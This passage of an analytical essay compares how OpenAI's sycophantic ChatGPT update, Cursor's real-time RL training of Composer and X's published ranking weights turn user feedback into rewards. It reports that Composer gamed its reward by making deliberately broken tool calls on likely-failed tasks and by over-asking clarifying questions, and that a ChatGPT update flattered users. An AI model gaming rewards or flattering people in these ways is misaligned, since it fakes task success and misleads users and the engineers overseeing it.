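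Users' feedback had contributed to the fault, but it also helped to expose it. A rating of a single answer rewards whatever pleased the user at that moment, but a company can notice a pattern by watching many conversations over a weekend. This pattern was unusually obvious, and Georgetown Law reports experts' warnings that later models may flatter people more skilfully and be harder to detect.

OpenAI staff chose how much each signal counted, users of earlier versions supplied the ratings, and training finished before release, so the weights did not adjust automatically while the model was in use. The case is therefore evidence about learning periodically from users of deployed models, and the way staff combined the signals may be partly to blame.

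OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more attention to hands-on testing, an optional early trial for interested users and fuller announcements of changes. These measures give staff more power to overrule users' approval, but the list did not include ending the use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward. According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them.

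### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lets its model learn from users much faster. In March 2026 it described a way to release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer giving the instructions.

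Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. Cursor then runs automated tests on the new version and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. Because the cycles are short, most of the feedback concerns the version that Cursor is training. Learning from an older version's feedback would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

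In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, but they come from people doing their own work rather than from paid raters or simulated users. Part of the reward depends on Composer's edits, so the measure of edits that stayed may be close to what the training optimised.

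Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. One involved tool calls, which Composer often needs to carry out a task, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 30 per cent chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded attempt carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

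The other exploit looked more like good behaviour: Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, which would otherwise have fallen steeply.

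Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, since a model can exploit any step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training, where each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". Real users want their work done and are less forgiving than a simulation, in which a model that cheats gets a higher score.

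That argument is plausible for code, where a broken edit soon annoys the person who asked for it. It is weaker for ChatGPT, because flattery pleases the person giving the rating. Even for code, users' annoyance did not lower the reward enough to keep Composer from learning the two exploits. Jackson and colleagues also reason that a model with a higher reward must be better if the reward captures what users want, but both exploits arose because the reward did not capture this.

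Cursor's model therefore kept learning from users, while its engineers decided how to turn users' actions into numbers and corrected those decisions by hand. Jackson and colleagues do not say how long either exploit lasted. With a new version every five hours, the model could go through more than 30 rounds of training on a faulty reward in a week. This speed makes the method attractive but leaves people less time to notice a problem.

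Feedback on an edit currently arrives within an hour, so it cannot reflect a security hole found months later. Cursor expects future models to work alone for longer, so users would give feedback less often, but on a finished result. It is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would avoid pooling feedback from programmers with different habits. But each version would have fewer users to learn from, and the method already needs large batches of feedback because individual responses are noisy.

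### Ranking weights that platforms publish

Facebook counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, which its users could not have known. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must identify the most significant criteria, give reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. The article does not require them to publish numerical weights, so a platform could say that comments matter more than likes without saying whether they count 2 or 30 times as much.

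X, formerly Twitter, has gone further by publishing code, though the early releases were incomplete. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the code Twitter released in 2023 left out key parameters and model weights. A file on the same site listed weights for the ranking formula, but Twitter soon changed it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned that such a list is useful only if the company keeps it current, because platforms often adjust their weights.

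Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in January 2026 to publish the code every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land (2026). Readers still disagreed about how the system worked. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* described the May release as little more than a single AI model, in contrast to the hundreds of hand-built features in the 2023 code. But the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found a weighted sum of 22 user actions in the same release, with weights tuned by engineers.

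On 13 August 2026, X published a much fuller version, including the weights it was using. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights.

| What the viewer might do | Weight |
|---|---|
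| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote the post or send it privately | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Many readers concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. X explained the next day that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A 4 per cent chance of a like adds 0.02 to a post's score, while a 0.004 per cent chance of a report subtracts only about 0.009.

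X's feed combines fixed and learned parts. A model learns from users' behaviour to predict what each viewer will do, and engineers decide how much each prediction counts. They count a reply ten times as much as an equally probable like, and training the model does not change that ratio.

X makes other value choices after computing the sum. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. A stranger's post that scores 0.10 therefore falls to 0.075, below a followed account's post that scores 0.08. X applies the same reduction to replies and reposts from followed accounts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. When two people follow each other, the weight on replying to the other's original posts rises from 5 to 20. A platform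 could describe its main criteria accurately without mentioning any of these settings.

Publishing a formula can also help people game it, a risk the Knight Institute raised about the 2023 release. An author who reads the August weights has a reason to ask followers to copy links. Organised reporting is less effective than the weight of −234 suggests, because the formula does not deduct points for each report. JOPR cautions that mass reports might still influence training or other parts of the system.

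Outsiders also need to know whether the published code is the code that X runs. In July 2026, X fixed a fault that may have pushed more posts from unfollowed accounts into people's feeds, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). That month, Musk promised to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes to the ranking, so the August weights may be out of date.

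### Selective accounts and missing comparisons

Companies choose which faults to describe. Cursor wrote about two exploits it had found and repaired, but any it hadn't noticed would be missing from its account. OpenAI explained its update after the behaviour had become public. The Facebook documents have the opposite bias, since a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, disclosed them to support complaints against the company. Facebook told Metz that significant research had gone into the score and that it had tested several versions before launch. These cases show that faults can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often fixed or learned weights fail.

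The companies' experiments also rarely isolate the effect of the weights. OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. To measure the effect of the thumbs-up reward, it would have had to train the same update without that reward and release both versions to similar users. Cursor's A/B tests support its claim that Composer improved, but they do not compare live training with an equal amount of extra training in simulations.

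Even a careful A/B test would miss some effects. Before launching its score, Facebook tested three versions on a subset of users. A Polish party had no reason to rewrite its posts for that subset, so the test could not have shown how parties would respond once the score applied to everyone.

Outside researchers can supply some of the missing comparisons. Stanford HAI describes a study by Stanford scholars which found that the posts X's feed promotes don't match users' stated values. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that turning on the algorithmic feed made some political opinions more conservative in an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. The experiment tested the whole feed, so it cannot show which weights were responsible or whether other weights would have had a different effect.

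The shift in opinion persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. Restoring an earlier version of a system, as OpenAI did, may therefore stop a fault without undoing its effects on users. If the system then learns from those users, some of its new feedback will reflect opinions that the faulty version helped to form, the problem Carroll and colleagues describe in theory.
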